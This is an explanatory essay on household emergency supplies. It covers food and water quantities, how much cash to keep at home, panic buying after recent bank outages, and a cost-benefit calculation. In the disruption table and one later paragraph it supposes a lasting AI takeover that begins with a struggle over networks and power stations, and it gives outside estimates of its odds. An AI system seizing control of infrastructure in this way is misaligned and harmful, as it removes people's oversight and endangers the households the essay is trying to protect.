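4 people × 14 days × 2,000 kcal = 112,000 kcal

Ordinary groceries can supply this quite cheaply:

| Item | Amount | Kilocalories (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Rice | 10 kg | 36,000 |
| Pasta | 8 kg | 28,000 |
| Cooking oil | 2 litres | 16,000 |
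| Peanut butter | 2 kg | 12,000 |
| Oats | 3 kg | 11,000 |
| Tinned beans | 24 tins | 9,000 |
| Total | | 112,000 |

The diet is dull, and a teenager will want more of it than a toddler, but it costs only about $125 at American supermarket prices. Most of it needs cooking, which takes perhaps 40 of the 212 litres of water and, without power, a camping stove. People must use the stove outdoors because the fumes can kill. A family that wants to eat everything cold from tins would need about 370 tins at 300 kilocalories each, nearly seven per person per day, which could easily cost $700.

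Rice and pasta are also easier to use up than special emergency rations, which families often leave in the garage until they expire. A family that eats a kilogram a week would finish the 18 kilograms in about four months, long before they went stale. If it puts new packets at the back of the cupboard and takes old ones from the front, it throws very little away.

### Which breakdowns the supplies fit

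The usefulness of each item depends heavily on what has failed.

| Disruption | Water | Food | Cash | What the supplies leave uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments down | No use, since taps still run | Two weeks without shopping | Petrol, medicine and other small purchases for a week or two | Rent, bills, online orders |
| Power and water down | Two weeks of drinking, cooking and light washing | Two weeks, given a way to cook | Some use, in shops that manage to open | Heating, medicine, toilets, phones |
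| Food deliveries halted | No use | Two weeks, or three on short rations | Some use, while anyone has food to sell | Baby formula, special diets |
| Epidemic | Little use unless water staff fall ill | Two weeks away from the shops | Little use | Medicine, masks, all the later months |
| Lasting AI takeover | Two weeks at most | Two weeks at most | Unknown | Nearly everything |
| Mass unemployment | No use | Two weeks of groceries | A day or two of living costs | Housing, years of lost pay |

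MCF's *Payments and cash in times of crisis*, a guide from Sweden's civil defence agency, recommends storing food first, because a family that can go a week without shopping has less to pay for when payments fail. Cash can cover the rest, but only if it is already in the house, because an outage can also disrupt withdrawals. When JPMorgan Chase's systems failed for several hours on 16 November, customers reported trouble withdrawing money as well as reaching their accounts, according to *JPMorgan Chase systems recovering following hourslong nationwide technical outage* (Mack, Casiano and Curto, 2026).

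A second bank account would have helped some of those customers, though perhaps fewer than expected. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) reports that the fault affected the wider financial system, and that users also reported outages or problems at Bank of America, U.S. Bank, Wells Fargo and the transfer service Zelle. A household's stored cash and food would not pay its mortgage, but a lender whose own computers are down is unlikely to treat a late payment as serious.

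Stored water is most valuable when the power and the taps fail together. A closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days, so it makes sense to eat that food first and save the tins. But food, water and cash don't heat a house, keep insulin cold or run an oxygen machine, and phones go flat within a day or two. Blankets, a battery radio and a spare month of prescription medicine would help with some of these problems for little money, although insurers often refuse to pay for early refills. Even Stuhlmüller's much longer checklist, as Landymore summarises it, doesn't include medicine.

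If food deliveries stop but utilities keep working, the family can cook normally and drink from the tap. It could also make the food last three weeks by eating two thirds as much each day, which would be unpleasant but safe for most healthy adults.

An epidemic would last far longer than the supplies, which would cover about 4 per cent of a year-long emergency. Two weeks of food and water would let a family stay out of the shops for the first fortnight, while others queued, but after that the family would have to shop or order deliveries. The supplies would also help if someone at home had to isolate later.

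A lasting AI takeover might begin with a confused struggle over networks and power stations, and two weeks of supplies could get a family through that stage. The supplies would hardly matter afterwards, since the family wouldn't need them if the AI kept the economy running, and they would run out if it didn't.

The supplies would help least with mass unemployment. An average American household spends more than $6,000 a month, so $125 of groceries and $400 in cash would cover less than three days of its usual spending. Someone who takes Faisal's account of mass unemployment seriously would do better to pay off debts and build up several months of savings before stocking up on food.

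### How much cash

Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, suggests in *New recommendations for public payment preparedness* that each adult keep 1,000 kronor (roughly $100) in cash at home to cover a week of essential purchases. The sum comes from the Swedish Consumer Agency's calculations of what people typically eat, according to Capital Business' *Sweden's central bank urges households to keep cash reserves amid global uncertainty* (2026). At that rate, two adults would need 4,000 kronor, or about $400, for two weeks.

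Other European authorities suggest more. The Connexion's *European Central Bank recommends keeping €70* describes a study that cites Dutch, Austrian and Finnish recommendations of between €70 and €100 per person, and recommends enough cash for about 72 hours of essentials. If the same rate of spending continued for two weeks, a family of four would need

4 × (€70 to €100) × 14/3 ≈ €1,300 to €1,900

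This is several times the Swedish figure, partly because the Swedish figure counts only adults. But both sums assume the family is buying its food, and a family that follows the supply advice already has two weeks of it. It could then spend the $400 on petrol, medicine and anything it forgot to store. That seems plenty for most families, and the Riksbank accepts that less would still help.

An American financial adviser suggested a different rule after the November outages. He told CNBC that he recommends keeping "three days of average cash spend" at home, and that people should now hold more, according to Inland News Today's *Amid recent banking outages, should you start carrying cash again?* (2026). The same story cites a Pew survey in which about 42 per cent of American adults used no cash in a typical week, so three days of their average cash spending would be nothing. A better starting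 point is what the family spends in shops by any payment method, minus the cost of the food it has stored.

Cash kept at home can be stolen or burned, and many American home insurance policies pay only about $200 for lost banknotes. It also earns no interest. At a rate of 4 per cent, keeping $400 in a drawer costs a tolerable $16 a year, but keeping $10,000 there would cost $400 a year, and a burglar could take much more. Probably the most likely way to lose the money is to spend it on everyday things and forget to replace it.

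Cash may also be useless in a power cut, because a supermarket may not open, or may open with no way to look up prices. If only one card network fails, a card from another network is more convenient than cash. The Riksbank's *Recommendations to the general public regarding payments* advises households to have both cash and a card from another network.

### Households with and without supplies

Governments recommend emergency kits with more confidence than the research supports. In 2016 the nursing researcher Tara Heagele published an article in the *American Journal of Public Health* titled "Lack of Evidence Supporting the Effectiveness of Disaster Supply Kits". Part of the problem is that the effect of kits is hard to measure. Households that store food also tend to have more money, and perhaps a car or relatives with a spare room. If they come through a hurricane in better shape than their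 neighbours, their supplies may not be the reason. Researchers could give kits to randomly chosen households and compare them with the rest, but they might wait decades for a disaster.

It is unclear how many people would go without drinking water when the taps fail if they had stored none, because neighbours share and relief workers usually bring bottled water within days, at least in rich countries. For a healthy family with a car, stored water may mostly save a long wait in a queue. It matters far more to someone who is housebound, or on an island where the road is gone.

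Two weeks of food and water would have prevented few of the deaths from cold, carbon monoxide and disrupted medical care that followed two past disasters. Texas health officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when much of the state lost power. They attributed about two thirds of them to cold and another 19 to carbon monoxide, which builds up when people run generators or burn fuel indoors. A camping stove used indoors could have added to these deaths. After Hurricane Maria, Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households in Puerto Rico and attributed about a third of the deaths that followed to delayed or interrupted medical care.

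This is a reason to add blankets and medicine to the list. It is a weaker argument against storing water, because most people who survive a disaster are never close to dying but still need water for those two weeks.

### Sudden buying and gradual buying

Families can also cause a shortage by preparing for one. According to *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October* (Lichtenberg, 2026), American toilet paper sales on 12 March 2020, as COVID spread, were 734 per cent higher than on the same day a year earlier.

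The economists Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith studied British shoppers' purchases from that spring and found that the extra demand came mainly from more households than usual buying storable goods. The average amount per trip rose only a little, though hoarders got much of the blame for the empty shelves. So even people following moderate advice can empty shelves if enough of them do it in the same week.

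Suppose one family in ten decides to store an extra two weeks of food. Together they need

0.1 × 2 weeks = 0.2 weeks of the shops' normal food sales

If a tenth of households all bought two weeks of extra food in the same week, total food sales that week would rise by 20 per cent. If they bought only rice, tins and similar goods, and those normally make up a fifth of sales, demand for those goods would double and some shops would run out. Spread over six months, the same purchases would raise sales of those goods by about 4 per cent, which would have little effect on supermarkets.

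The buying before the letter was somewhere in between. By 15 November, Costco had sold out of 21 of the 26 expensive generators on its website, including one that cost about $7,000. CBS News' *Consumers stock their doomsday pantries as tech outages cause jitters* (2026) reports that Walmart was also selling more generators and tinned food. Survival Frog sells emergency food and radios, and its founder, Byron Walker, told Axios that sales from 27 October to 16 November were 450 per cent higher than in earlier weeks. *Doomsday prepping goes mainstream* (Lotz, 2026) reports that tinned meat and other food sold best.

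These figures are less alarming than they sound. Walker gave a percentage but no sales figures, and a few thousand new customers can multiply a small shop's sales. Costco's sales are a better guide to buying across the country. Analysts at the investment bank Mizuho estimated that its American sales growth rose from about 8 per cent to between 11 and 12 per cent, and Lichtenberg notes that holiday shopping may account for some of the increase. An extra three or four percentage points of growth is not enough to clear the country's shelves of rice. Generators sold out because shops keep few of them in stock.

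The technology failures, which the press mostly blamed, cannot fully explain the buying, because it began more than two weeks before the first of them. Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026) quotes Costco's finance chief attributing the October buying to "a variety of concerns on social media". Walker credits the British and European advice to store three days of supplies and the Pentagon's plan for its bases, which also started a rumour of a 90-day national blackout. If he is right, calm official advice in one country helped set off hurried buying in another. Vice President JD Vance then told Fox News that people did not need to stock up. Jurkovic did not start the rush, since he posted his letter about a month after it began, but the press accounts do not suggest that he told readers to buy slowly.

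Gradual buying should also leave more for other people in a shortage. A coach known online as the "Queen of Doomsday" told Lotz that "one more person prepared is one less person to worry about". The effect is small unless many people prepare. If a shop has three days of stock and no deliveries, and one household in ten stays at home and lives on its own supplies, the stock lasts about eight hours longer (3 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 3.3 days). If half of households do so, it lasts six days.

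That assumes prepared households do stay at home, but they may be the most anxious people in town and the first to rush to the shops. Walker's statement that most of Survival Frog's recent buyers were new customers is a small hint that they don't rush. Sales were five and a half times their earlier level, so old customers buying at their usual rate would account for only about 18 per cent. Walker's remark is consistent with that share, but also with many others. The harm from sudden buying is well documented, but the case that gradual buying brings relief later rests mainly on arithmetic.

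Much the same is true of cash. Faella and Zamora-Pérez (2025), in *Keep calm and carry cash*, studied demand for euro banknotes during COVID, Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Greek debt crisis and the Iberian blackout of April 2025. Dmitracova, in *‘Keep calm and carry cash’*, reports that demand rose sharply in all four. According to Particle.news' *ECB Urges Households to Keep €70–100 in Cash as 72‑Hour Backup*, euro note issuance rose by more than €140 billion during COVID, and by about 36 per cent in countries near Ukraine in 2022.

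Cards kept working in most places during COVID, so many people presumably wanted cash for reassurance or as savings. In the Iberian blackout, cash was for a while the only way many people could pay. But cash machines also need electricity, so cash helped only those who already had some when the blackout started.

It is harder to tell whether Americans rushed to withdraw money after the Chase outage. Lichtenberg cites a Federal Reserve figure of about $2.5 trillion of currency in circulation, roughly 3 per cent more than a year earlier, but it covers the week ending 11 November, five days before the outage. If each of the roughly 130 million American households took out $400, the total would be $52 billion, or about 2 per cent of the currency in circulation. Banks could easily supply that over a few months, but cash machines would be empty by evening if everyone tried to withdraw it on the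 same afternoon.

### When the supplies are worth their cost

A family that rotates its food might waste a fifth of it each year, or $25. Containers that last ten years cost $16 a year, and keeping $400 in cash gives up another $16 in interest. Two hours a year spent checking dates and refilling water, at $20 an hour, add $40. The net cost is $97, or about $100 a year.

If p is the chance in a given year of an emergency in which the supplies help, they are worth buying when

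value to the household in that emergency > yearly cost ÷ p

Suppose half of Jurkovic's 5 to 20 per cent for the end of 2027 is disruption that a family could get through, although neither press account gives such a split. Then p is between 2.5 and 10 per cent, and the supplies are worth buying only if their value to the family in such a disruption would be more than $4,000 at 2.5 per cent, or $1,000 at 10 per cent. A family could easily spend $1,000 on a few nights in a hotel to escape a town without water, and $4,000 over two weeks would not be absurd.

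At much lower odds the sum looks very different:

| Chance that the supplies help that year | Break-even value at $100 a year | Break-even value at $30 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,000 | $300 |
| 2.5% | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| 1.1% | About $9,100 | About $2,700 |
| 0.1% | $100,000 | $30,000 |

If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the supplies must be worth $100,000 in the emergency. That is far more than any hotel bill, so they would have to save lives. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million, which makes $100,000 equivalent to cutting the chance that someone in the household dies by 1 in 130. Rice and bottled water probably wouldn't cut the risk that much for a healthy family, considering what people died of in Texas and Puerto Rico. A reduction that large is more plausible for a frail person who lives alone.

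The 1.1 per cent row adds a 1 per cent yearly chance of an ordinary emergency, such as a storm or a contaminated reservoir, to the 0.1 per cent from AI. This cuts the break-even value from $100,000 to about $9,100. A lower cost reduces it further, and $30 a year is realistic for someone who already owns the containers, doesn't count the time and wastes only half as much food. For a family that already follows the Red Cross's advice, the only added cost is about $16 a year for the cash.
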